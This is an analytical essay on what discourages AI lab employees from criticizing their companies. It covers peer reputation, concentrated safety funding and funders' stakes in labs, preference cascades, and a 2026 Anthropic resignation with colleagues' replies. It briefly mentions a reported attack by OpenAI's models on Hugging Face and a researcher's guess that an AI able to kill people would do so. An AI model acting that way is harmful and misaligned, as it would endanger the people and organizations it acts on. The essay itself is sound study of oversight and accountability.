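Nanda also doubted that speaking publicly would achieve much. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, was already giving the warning, and Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees had joined him. He preferred memos and frank discussion in company channels, which colleagues would see but journalists would not. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that even 12 respected people inside one lab could change which opinions seemed acceptable there. Soares agreed that internal efforts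 were probably better for a little-known researcher.

Nanda and Soares disagreed most about what it would mean if an employer objected. Nanda thought that a researcher who was too blunt on a podcast would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might risk being fired only by repeatedly defying instructions. He considered this normal for a large company and accepted it because interviews were a small part of his work. Soares thought that a lab that restricted interviews this way would be using its safety researchers to reassure the public, and that those researchers could probably do as much good elsewhere.

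LessWrong's readers seem to have liked both the request and the bluntest answers to it. Ishual and Bagiński's post appears in an audio series that includes only posts chosen by the forum's editors or scoring at least 125. Commenters remarked that Gao's statement was getting a lot of upvotes and thanks, and one was puzzled that so many readers had voted to disagree with Nanda. The forum counts agreement separately from approval, so those votes don't mean readers thought less of him. Nanda was surprised by the enthusiasm for Gao's statement, because even someone who opposed a government ban could accept it. An employee may therefore be able to get credit for speaking out with a fairly mild statement.

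### When peers are entitled to trust a critic less

One of the post's authors defended using standing as a reward by comparing it to how people treat a conference guest who takes all the pizza while others are waiting. The guest gets dirty looks and perhaps a bad reputation, but nobody has threatened him. The author argued that people may give their respect and friendship to those they think deserve it, and that someone who gets less than the maximum has not been punished. One commenter answered that withholding respect from people who don't comply is still a threat. Another predicted that such a norm would eventually pressure researchers into making statements more extreme than their views.

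Similar reasoning can justify trusting a critic less. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody can check every accusation, so people have to rely partly on the accuser's reputation.
2. Someone who has made careless accusations is more likely than others to make them again.
3. If careless accusers get the same hearing as careful ones, people will believe more false accusations, and the accused will suffer for it.
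4. Colleagues don't owe their full trust and cooperation to someone who has blamed them unfairly.
5. Peers may therefore fairly take some standing away from some critics because of what they said.

Judging people by their reputation saves time, and past carelessness is a reason for caution. The writer who called Anthropic untrustworthy admitted that his two earlier critiques were fairly low-effort, and the one about the startup began as a rumour from a single source. Readers who remembered them had some reason to be wary of the new post. He said he had taken far more care with it, and when someone questioned the accuracy of a quotation, he removed it and apologized. A fair reader should take that into account too. Resentment over unfair blame is also understandable. If Mara's post misdescribed Lena's safety tests, Lena could reasonably refuse to write another paper with her.

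But this assumes that peers can tell a careless critic from an accurate one. The people best placed to judge an accusation against a lab often work there, have friends there or own shares in a lab. They may sincerely mistake an accurate accusation for an unfair one, particularly if it concerns something they helped to do. The critic may also know of a document that would settle the matter but be unable to show it, in which case people who haven't seen it have little way to tell whether the accusation is true.

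Peers who mistake accurate critics for careless ones could discourage sound criticism. In a hypothetical case, 100 employees criticize their labs, 60 accurately and 40 carelessly. Their peers think less of 80% of the careless critics and 30% of the accurate ones, so 50 people lose standing, and 18 of them were right. An employee with a sound complaint would face a 30% chance of losing standing and might well keep quiet. Careful people probably value a reputation for care more than others do, so they may be the first to give up, which would raise the share of careless critics among those who still speak.

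The commenter who faulted the Anthropic post conceded part of this, admitting that a high standard makes criticism more burdensome. The commenter wanted the writer to make fewer claims, substantiate each one well, and only then discuss their implications. This is good advice for most critics, because it gives the accused something definite to answer and makes it easier for others to see who is right. It helps less when a contract prevents the critic from substantiating anything. Peers could at least apply a similar standard to themselves by asking whether they can name an error before deciding that a critic is unreliable.

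### Signs that the fear is larger than the cost

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, commenting on Bagiński and Buteau's post, recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at the labs, especially at OpenAI. Even during a period when they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, they were scared of making people angry enough to fire them. In hindsight, they thought there was often nothing concrete worth fearing. They had come to believe that very few people react to a controversial statement based on their own opinion of it, and that almost everyone is watching what everyone else will do. If so, a whole office could avoid a subject that hardly anyone there would mind hearing about. One person's recollection can't establish how colleagues would have reacted, but it shows that employees can be afraid to speak without a definite threat.

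Gao and the Anthropic employee offer some support, since both had spoken repeatedly and neither described losing much by it. They are not a random sample, though, because employees who had spoken once, lost their team's trust and regretted it would have been less likely to volunteer another opinion on a public forum. Speaking may also do less harm to the standing of well-established employees, because their colleagues have years of other evidence about their judgement.

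Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case of a critic whose standing rose. TIME profiled him in 2024 and credited his choice with fuelling a wider conversation about AI safety and corporate responsibility. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. It became one of the most widely read works on AI risk, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. In the debate about taking a public stance, Soares cited Kokotajlo as evidence that a researcher who resigns and explains why can make it easier for others to speak.

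Several things made his criticism unusually easy to trust. He already had a reputation for forecasting AI progress, and he had been willing to give up a lot of money, so few people could doubt his sincerity. The terms he objected to became public in May 2024, and OpenAI then withdrew them. By that time, the company also had little goodwill left among safety researchers. An unknown engineer whose complaint nobody outside the lab can verify may not be received as well.

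His fame is also weak evidence of his standing with the colleagues who stayed at OpenAI, most of whom have not said publicly what they think of his judgement. People know his story partly because it went well. A critic whose post attracted 40 readers, and who then slowly stopped receiving drafts and invitations, would be much harder to find.

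## How criticism can affect a person's chances of funding

Critics who lose respect in their field can also lose funding, particularly if they need a grant. Suppose Mara, the critic in the hypothetical case, wants to start a small group that checks the labs' safety tests. She needs money to pay three people before she has any results to show. A funder who has never met her will ask people in the field what they think of her, and one of them may be Tom, who has decided that she exaggerates.

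Some people in AI safety worry that grants discourage criticism of the labs. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Many critics who leave a lab go on to work that depends on grants.
2. A few funders supply most of the money for such work.
3. Those funders have financial or personal ties to the labs.
4. Funders with such ties penalize people who criticize the labs.
5. Critics expect this and hold back.

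If all five are true, the public never hears some criticism because the people who could make it need funding. But critics may hold back merely because they believe funders penalize criticism, even if no funder ever has.

### Which critics need grants

Several well-known critics now run organizations that depend on donations. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*. Jacob Hilton, who signed the 2024 open letter with him, leads the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser at OpenAI until October 2024, has since accused the company of rewriting the history of its safety practices. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies.

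Other critics have found money elsewhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, publicly criticized its security and then started an investment firm. Some former employees are also rich enough to pay for their own research. Transformer reported that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026. Such a sale might spare someone who joined in 2021 from ever needing a grant, but a recent hire with few shares might need one within months of leaving.

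Nobody seems to have counted how many critics end up in grant-funded work. The famous cases probably make the share look too high, because critics who found organizations stay in the news, unlike those who take ordinary software jobs. But the share may be growing, because Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is looking for founders inside the labs. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI safety grantmaking wrote that many people, especially staff at frontier companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. The post also announced a programme to find and fund them.

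### Where the money comes from

In 2024, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, compares Coefficient with other funders. Many of its figures are estimates from public information. Its 2025 total for Coefficient adds up the public grants of two Coefficient funds and is a little higher than Coefficient's own figure.

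| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Number of grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | unknown | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | unknown | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million |
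| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250 million |

The bulletin also lists a few smaller funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects with grants of $5,000 to $200,000. The bulletin puts the fund's giving at about $3 million, less than in the past, and warns of delays while the fund is in transition.

The listed funders together gave roughly $550 million in 2025, about 72% of it from Coefficient. If the estimates for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 56% while the total more than triples. Some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient considers this concentration a problem. In October 2025 it urged other donors to enter the field and correct its blind spots, Transformer reports.

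A single critic may care more about the number of grants than about their total value. Coefficient's grants averaged about $1.8 million. Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers decide independently, made slightly more grants than Coefficient, averaging about $26,000. Without Coefficient's help, Mara might be able to support herself for a few months, but she would have trouble building a large organization.

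A critic's chances also depend on how a funder chooses its grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and its method favours an applicant with one enthusiastic supporter over one whom everybody finds acceptable. This should help critics, who tend to divide opinion. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, according to the bulletin, so if its staff never think of Mara, she could miss out on a grant without being told. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Fewer people can therefore block a grant to a critic, but each of them has more influence.

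### Which funders have money in the labs

The main funders' ties to Anthropic go back to its first investment round, in 2021. Anthropic said Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a Swiss nonprofit that now operates as Macroscopic. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of Coefficient's money. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences. By the bulletin's figures, these four funders gave about 86% of the 2025 total.

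Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. He presumably can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if it has kept the shares and Anthropic does well.

Tallinn has defended his own investment, describing his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere, that he gives more when he is richer, and that safety work will need his money most if AI advances quickly. He admits that he hesitated because investing would signal approval of the company. He has also said that he gives less than he otherwise could because shares in private companies are hard to sell, so a stock-market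 listing for Anthropic could give him more to spend.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer well known on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he thought owning part of the company might bias what he believed and said about it. A grantmaker whose budget depends on Anthropic shares could become biased in the same way without deciding to punish anyone.

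A funder with a financial interest in Anthropic has no obvious reason to mind criticism of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation does have a reason, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. A critic of one company might therefore be welcome at a funder with a financial interest in the other. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said it definitely wasn't, and that it did not have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between the two companies. The article nevertheless describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

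Funders and labs are also connected by marriages, friendships and people who move between them, and these ties are harder to measure than shares. Mathews and Goldman note that Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), some of the people it tries to hire think they could do about as much good in safety jobs at big AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. A grantmaker who may want such a job later has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

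Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests may overlap with their work. The legal team can then recommend an independent reviewer or ask the grantmaker to withdraw. But the public summary covers only staff, not the donors whose money they distribute. It is also written mainly with applicants in mind, so a grantmaker might not think to mention a close friend who works at the lab that the applicant criticized.

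The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that financial dependence does damage even if nobody abuses it. It compares safety organizations that rely on Anthropic wealth with a research institute that a drug company pays to evaluate its drugs. Even if the institute is honest and the drugs are good, the funding makes the institute less able to report that a drug doesn't work. The comparison is strongest for organizations that assess Anthropic's models, and weaker for critics who have no funder yet and for money that passes through grantmakers who don't work for the company.

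### How Anthropic's wealth could change the picture

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. In March, Transformer used an estimate that each held about 1.8% of the company, which made the pledges worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion. By June the valuation had risen to $965 billion, according to a second Fortune article (2026). That would make the pledges worth about $97 billion, or somewhat less if new investors have diluted the founders' shares. Other employees have pledged shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match their gifts.

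The value of these promises depends on the share price. In October 2026 Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. A listing would make it much easier for donors to turn shares into grants, but the price could fall before they do. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion for philanthropy. Berger worked out that if donors spent 10% of this each year, they would give something like $40 billion a year. He also said Coefficient had basically no idea how large its own part would be.

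If 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A possible wave of new donations is already affecting grants, as Coefficient names it as one reason for expanding safety organizations now.

Critics could depend less on Coefficient if there were many new donors. Mara would need only a few donors who admired her post. But donors from Anthropic would share an employer and often friends, and they would own part of a company that some critics want to stop. Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute will receive little of the money. It quotes a forum user who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

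That is only a prediction, and Anthropic's employees don't all think alike. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's criticism, and an employee with similar views might want to fund more such criticism.

Some organizations refuse this kind of money to protect their independence. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does take money from large labs. A strict rule makes a critic more credible but leaves fewer donors to ask, so a critic who adopted METR's rule could become more dependent on Coefficient.

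### Whether funders penalize critics

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has made the most direct accusation. She has written that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause in AI development, either as a policy or as a campaign. She now believes that its real motive was to serve Anthropic's interests, and that many people in EA followed its lead. Elmore has never worked at a lab. She knows firsthand what the funder told her, but she can only infer its motive.

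There are more ordinary explanations. Grantmakers may have thought a pause was politically impossible, or that protests would not bring it closer. One reader of Elmore's accusation thought people in EA mostly disagreed with her about such practical questions, and others complained that her tone drove away potential supporters. PauseAI US is also small, with three employees and a projected annual budget of $440,000. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its own impact, and a small grant can take nearly as long to investigate as a large one.

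Funders may also avoid controversial people to protect themselves. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, stopped funding several areas, including parts of the rationalist community. Moskovitz said at the time that unpopular grants used up the foundation's attention and reputation as well as its money. He wasn't talking about former lab employees, but a funder who thinks this way might turn down a critic because the criticism attracted controversy, even if the funder doesn't mind the criticism itself. Opponents later used old grants to discredit Coxon, so funders have some reason to expect trouble.

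Several grants suggest that funders don't punish all criticism. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, publicly criticized Anthropic in 2025 for quietly weakening one of its security requirements. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million that November, Smith reports, and its grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI, although these would restrict a company he invested in.

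Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, has criticized both Anthropic and Coefficient for years. His organization lost a major source of money when Good Ventures withdrew in 2024. But in 2026, Moskovitz and Tallinn helped provide the initial money for Lightcone Commons, a fund that Habryka announced and that, according to the bulletin, is expected to give away $20 million that year. Moskovitz would be unlikely to give Habryka money to distribute if he wanted to punish him for speaking.

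Neither Greenblatt nor Habryka left a frontier lab to become a critic. Brundage did leave one, and his institute named Coefficient among its backers when it launched in January 2026. But he had criticized OpenAI, and Coefficient's main donors have no known stake in that company, so his case is weak evidence of how Coefficient would treat a former Anthropic employee.

No former lab employee seems to have publicly documented losing a grant because of criticism, but even a large penalty would be hard to notice. Suppose a funder accepts one in five ordinary proposals but only one in ten from critics. If 100 critics apply, the funder rejects 90 of them, and it would have rejected 80 of those anyway. Only the other 10 lost a grant by speaking, and none of the 90 can tell whether they are among those 10. The rejection of a strong proposal doesn't show a penalty either, because Coefficient expects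 to keep refusing even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

### Why critics might hold back anyway

Evidence that people fear criticizing funders is much easier to find than proof that funders punish critics. In 2023 an EA writer who had done some grantmaking wrote that people were particularly nervous about criticizing funders and top leaders, because there were only a few funders and their opinions seemed highly correlated. People who didn't know the funders well could feel that upsetting one would bar them for life from almost every senior position in the movement. The writer knew many of the funders personally and respected most of them, but was still nervous around them.

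The same writer compared this with criticizing a manager. An employee usually gains little by it, and even a pleasant manager might have, say, a 3% chance of resenting it. The manager can hide the resentment and act on it later, so the employee may never find out. Similarly, funders rarely criticize an organization publicly and instead don't fund it. They also find it awkward to answer public criticism because they can look like bullies. The writer thought that people would struggle to trust funders who couldn't easily reply in public but could act in private.

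One commenter, who had often criticized parts of EA himself, knew many people who doubted the movement's focus on the far future but had decided that it wasn't smart to say so. He suspected that powerful people underestimate this problem because the people they work with mostly agree with them and feel safe objecting to details, while people with deeper objections stay silent.

By contrast, an academic who runs a blog critical of EA reported being regularly invited to speak at EA conferences and said that many effective altruists read the criticisms in full. The academic had sometimes felt frightened and could not rule out being penalized in future, but found EA more open to critics than many other communities. However, a conference invitation costs the movement much less than a grant.

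These comments were about criticizing EA, and criticizing a lab may feel safer or more dangerous. The former alignment researcher in Berkeley who toned down his opinion of his old employer is a closer example. Neither he nor the EA writer described a threat from a funder.

Employees who plan to give money away may be tempted to keep quiet too. One person who joined Anthropic in 2021 listed in advance the events that would be reasons to resign, and promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. The donations may be harder to ignore than the pay, because an employee who keeps quiet to protect a donation can believe that the silence helps someone else.

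## Fear of dissenting alone and the Coxon resignation

An employee who keeps quiet to protect a friendship, a grant or a future donation also makes speaking up a little harder for the next person. Colleagues can't see private doubts, so several people in the same office may each believe they are the only one with doubts.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people misstate their beliefs in public because of the reactions they expect. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he wrote that people deciding what to say weigh the chance of changing the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of being honest. One voice among thousands rarely changes an outcome, so the choice is mostly between reputation and honesty. An engineer who signs a petition she disagrees with is falsifying her preference. If she says nothing instead, she hasn't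 misled anyone directly, but colleagues may still take her silence for agreement.

Kuran used this idea to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everybody, including the dissidents. Many people disliked their government but didn't know how many others did. When a few protested and got away with it, others found it safer to join, and the crowds grew within weeks. This is called a preference cascade, because each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. Kuran added that people also falsify their preferences afterwards, when those who had been content with the old order say they always opposed it.

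### How one person can decide what a hundred do

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how two nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model also applies to employees deciding whether to criticize a lab.

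In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks without waiting for anybody. The employee with a threshold of 1 has now seen one person speak, and joins. Those two speakers are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2 to join, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If one employee's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first employee still speaks, but nobody else does. Two employees now need to see two speakers before they join, and the rest need to see more. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of speakers has fallen from 100 to 1.

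The two groups share 99 of their 100 thresholds, yet a journalist would probably describe the first as a company in revolt and the second as a contented company with one malcontent. Observers can therefore infer little from silence about what employees think or how close they are to speaking. Unanimity can also mislead, because the employee with a threshold of 99 may disagree with everyone else and join only to avoid being the sole holdout.

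Granovetter also considered how friendships can change the result if people give a friend's action twice the weight of a stranger's. Suppose that, in the second group, one of the two employees waiting for two speakers is a friend of the first speaker. That employee counts the first speaker as two and joins. The other then sees two speakers and joins, and the cascade reaches 100 again. Overlapping ties could therefore help dissent spread as well as suppress it, depending on whether a critic's friends speak up or stay quiet.

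Nobody has measured these thresholds at a lab. The model also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, whereas an employee at a company of thousands may notice only what a dozen colleagues do. But it fits the recollection of the former OpenAI and DeepMind employee who thought almost everyone was watching what everyone else would do.

### The letter that nearly everyone at OpenAI signed

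OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday morning about 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman. The number of signatories soon passed 700.

According to later accounts, some of them signed under pressure from colleagues. Business Insider reported in December 2023, citing a current employee, that long-serving staff with a lot of money at stake had drafted the letter and called others late Sunday night to urge them to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that employees were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She also said they had been led to believe the company would collapse unless he returned.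 Toner had good reason to prefer this explanation to the idea that nearly all the staff thought she was wrong.

The letter may also have been largely sincere. Many employees liked working for Altman, and the board had given them no examples of his alleged lack of candour. Even employees with no strong opinion of him could reasonably have thought that losing the chief executive, most of the senior researchers and Microsoft's goodwill in one week would ruin the company.

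They also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation from earlier that year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the staff walked out. An employee with a million dollars in shares could sign sincerely, wanting Altman back mainly because the shares would be worth little without him.

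These motives can easily produce near-unanimity. Suppose 460 of the 770 wanted Altman back and signed at once. Anyone willing to follow 460 colleagues would then sign too, and the total could pass 700 with real support of only about 60%. A secret ballot would have shown whether 700 people really wanted him back, but a list of names that colleagues can read doesn't.

At least one signature on the letter did not reveal what the signer had thought of Altman the week before. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted with the board to dismiss Altman on the Friday. On the Monday he signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. In 2025 he testified in a lawsuit that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He may have signed because he had changed his mind over the weekend, feared for the company or given way to pressure.

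### What Coxon wrote and who answered

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Axios reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested.

He explained himself in a seven-post thread on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first post, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that can improve itself. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilization. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He urged researchers at the labs to consider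 whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". He also suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

The third post was the most relevant to preference falsification. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

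*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows that the opening post had 169 million views and about 791,000 likes within a week. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied to the third post less than 90 minutes after it appeared. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted his own thread the same night. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further responses from the next day, including one from Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Turner said that Coxon was right about what researchers believe.

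The table separates what current staff said about the danger from what they said about the companies.

| Person | On the danger | On the companies' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Extinction or something as bad could come in the next few years | Companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals |
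| Joe Benton, Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" | No separate comment quoted |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic | No viable scientific plan yet for the risks of self-improving AI | No separate comment quoted |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Would give up all equity for a 1% better chance of survival | No separate comment quoted |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Humanity will be lucky to avoid every bad outcome at this "terrifying pace" | Heartened by OpenAI, in Zeteo's summary |
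| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Agrees with Coxon much more than he disagrees | The industry lied about the risks for too long and should slow down |

Amodei responded last, telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. The remark about lying comes from CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview published the same day. Amodei had also just published an essay on slowing AI development. The essay ruled out halting training, paddo points out, so Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his most drastic solution.

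Coxon had prepared for some publicity. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview before posting, and paddo notes that the story appeared 18 minutes before the thread. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to share it. Lambert considers this normal practice and thinks nobody expected the thread to spread so far. But if some colleagues knew of the plan, they had time to think about their replies and perhaps learn what others would say.

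### Whether earlier critics met silence

Coxon's resignation can be compared with two earlier ones. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. By those figures, Coxon's post drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

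paddo argues that colleagues made the difference, because earlier critics met silence from inside the company and Coxon met agreement. The claim is wrong about Leike. Altman replied publicly that he was very sad to see Leike go and that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Altman and Brockman followed with a longer statement defending OpenAI's record. Gretchen Krueger wrote a few days later that she shared Leike's concerns, though she had already resigned as well.

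Leike seems to have lacked a group of serving colleagues who agreed with him under their own names. The current OpenAI employees who supported the open letter a few weeks later did so anonymously. Leike had accused the company of specific failings, including leaving his team short of computing power, so a colleague who endorsed his criticism would have been saying that particular managers had made bad decisions.

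The claim is closer to the truth for Sharma, since news coverage of his resignation doesn't seem to have named any Anthropic employee who endorsed it. But Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from several crises at once and gave few details about the company, so colleagues had little to confirm or deny. Those who said nothing in public may also have sympathized with him in private.

Coxon's larger audience may explain part of the difference in replies. A post with 169 million views will draw more responses than one with a million, even if colleagues are equally willing to speak, and journalists are more likely to collect those responses. That audience may have grown for reasons unrelated to the labs' staff. Lichtenberg attributes the growth to public anger about data centres, which turned into majority opposition only around the time Sharma left. Lambert points to recent events such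 as the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Whether it was a preference cascade

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. That description is right only if employees already held the opinion, hid it because they feared how others would react, and then spoke because earlier speakers had made speaking safer.

There is good evidence that many already shared the concern. Wang described it as "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, still valued the thread for revealing what people at the two companies think. Lambert believes a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a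 majority.

The evidence that they had been hiding it is much weaker. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs (Nolan says more than 1,300) had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published another warning two days before Coxon resigned. Leo Gao and others had said similar things on LessWrong the year before.

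Hubinger is an especially poor example of someone breaking a silence. Stanciuc presented Hubinger's reply as the first time someone so senior had been this honest about Anthropic's record, but Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift*, citing the *Washington Post*, that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the change was in the public's readiness to listen. In a 2022 talk, before he joined Anthropic, Hubinger guessed that an AI which thought it could kill people would do so. He risked less by saying this than an employee would have, but that explanation fits his later posts less well.

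The order of the replies could fit a cascade. Hubinger answered Coxon, Wolfe answered Hubinger about three hours later, and Wang and Thomas followed the next day. Wolfe may have found it easier to speak after a senior person at a rival lab had done so. But the four may also have been reacting independently to the same event, since people across the industry saw the thread that evening, and reporters and relatives were presumably asking about it.

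A better test would compare what each person had said in public before 8 September with what they said afterwards. In a cascade, many employees would speak out for the first time, with the most cautious coming last. Zeteo's list named nine people, including Coxon and at least one other former employee. Others certainly spoke, but the known number is small compared with the number who signed the July letter, and at least one of the most prominent had spoken out long before. If there was a cascade among lab employees, more of it probably happened in July than in September.

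Lichtenberg instead uses the availability cascade, an idea Kuran developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Unlike a preference cascade, which reveals opinions people already had, it gives them new ones. This may describe the wider public fairly well, since most people who read Coxon's thread had no private knowledge of the labs to reveal.

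Kuran's point about falsification after a cascade also applies here. By the time Amodei agreed with Coxon, an Anthropic employee who thought the danger was negligible had little to gain by saying so. Their silence would look like agreement, just as a worried employee's silence might have looked like contentment the year before.

### What was cheap to agree with

Coxon's thread described what people at the labs believe, accused the companies of acting irresponsibly, and called for action. His colleagues mostly confirmed his account of those beliefs. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" in response to the third post, about beliefs, rather than the first, about irresponsibility. He then defended Anthropic's intentions. Turner quoted the same post as Hubinger. Wang quoted the accusation, and she may have meant her remark about a common sentiment to cover it, but she then wrote only about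 the lack of a scientific plan.

Anthropic employees probably risk little by agreeing that AI is dangerous. The company's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Amodei's estimate of around 25% is well above Hubinger's minimum of 10%. The two figures may not cover the same outcomes or period, but an employee who gives a lower number than the chief executive isn't obviously defying anyone. The belief also helps justify working there, since a safety-minded company is more necessary if the technology is dangerous.

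Some replies went further. As Anthropic prepared to go public, Hubinger told 40 million viewers that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve its central safety problem. Marks wrote that commercial pressure was one reason the companies kept building. Both remarks could have worried investors. Marks and Wang both said they were writing in a personal capacity, which suggests they saw some risk in seeming to speak for Anthropic.

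Marks's remark about senior employees also concerned the distribution of opinion inside the labs, which outsiders could not easily have known. In Granovetter's terms, such information can matter more than another argument about AI. A junior researcher who learns that her managers are more worried than she is has less reason to expect them to resent her for worrying.

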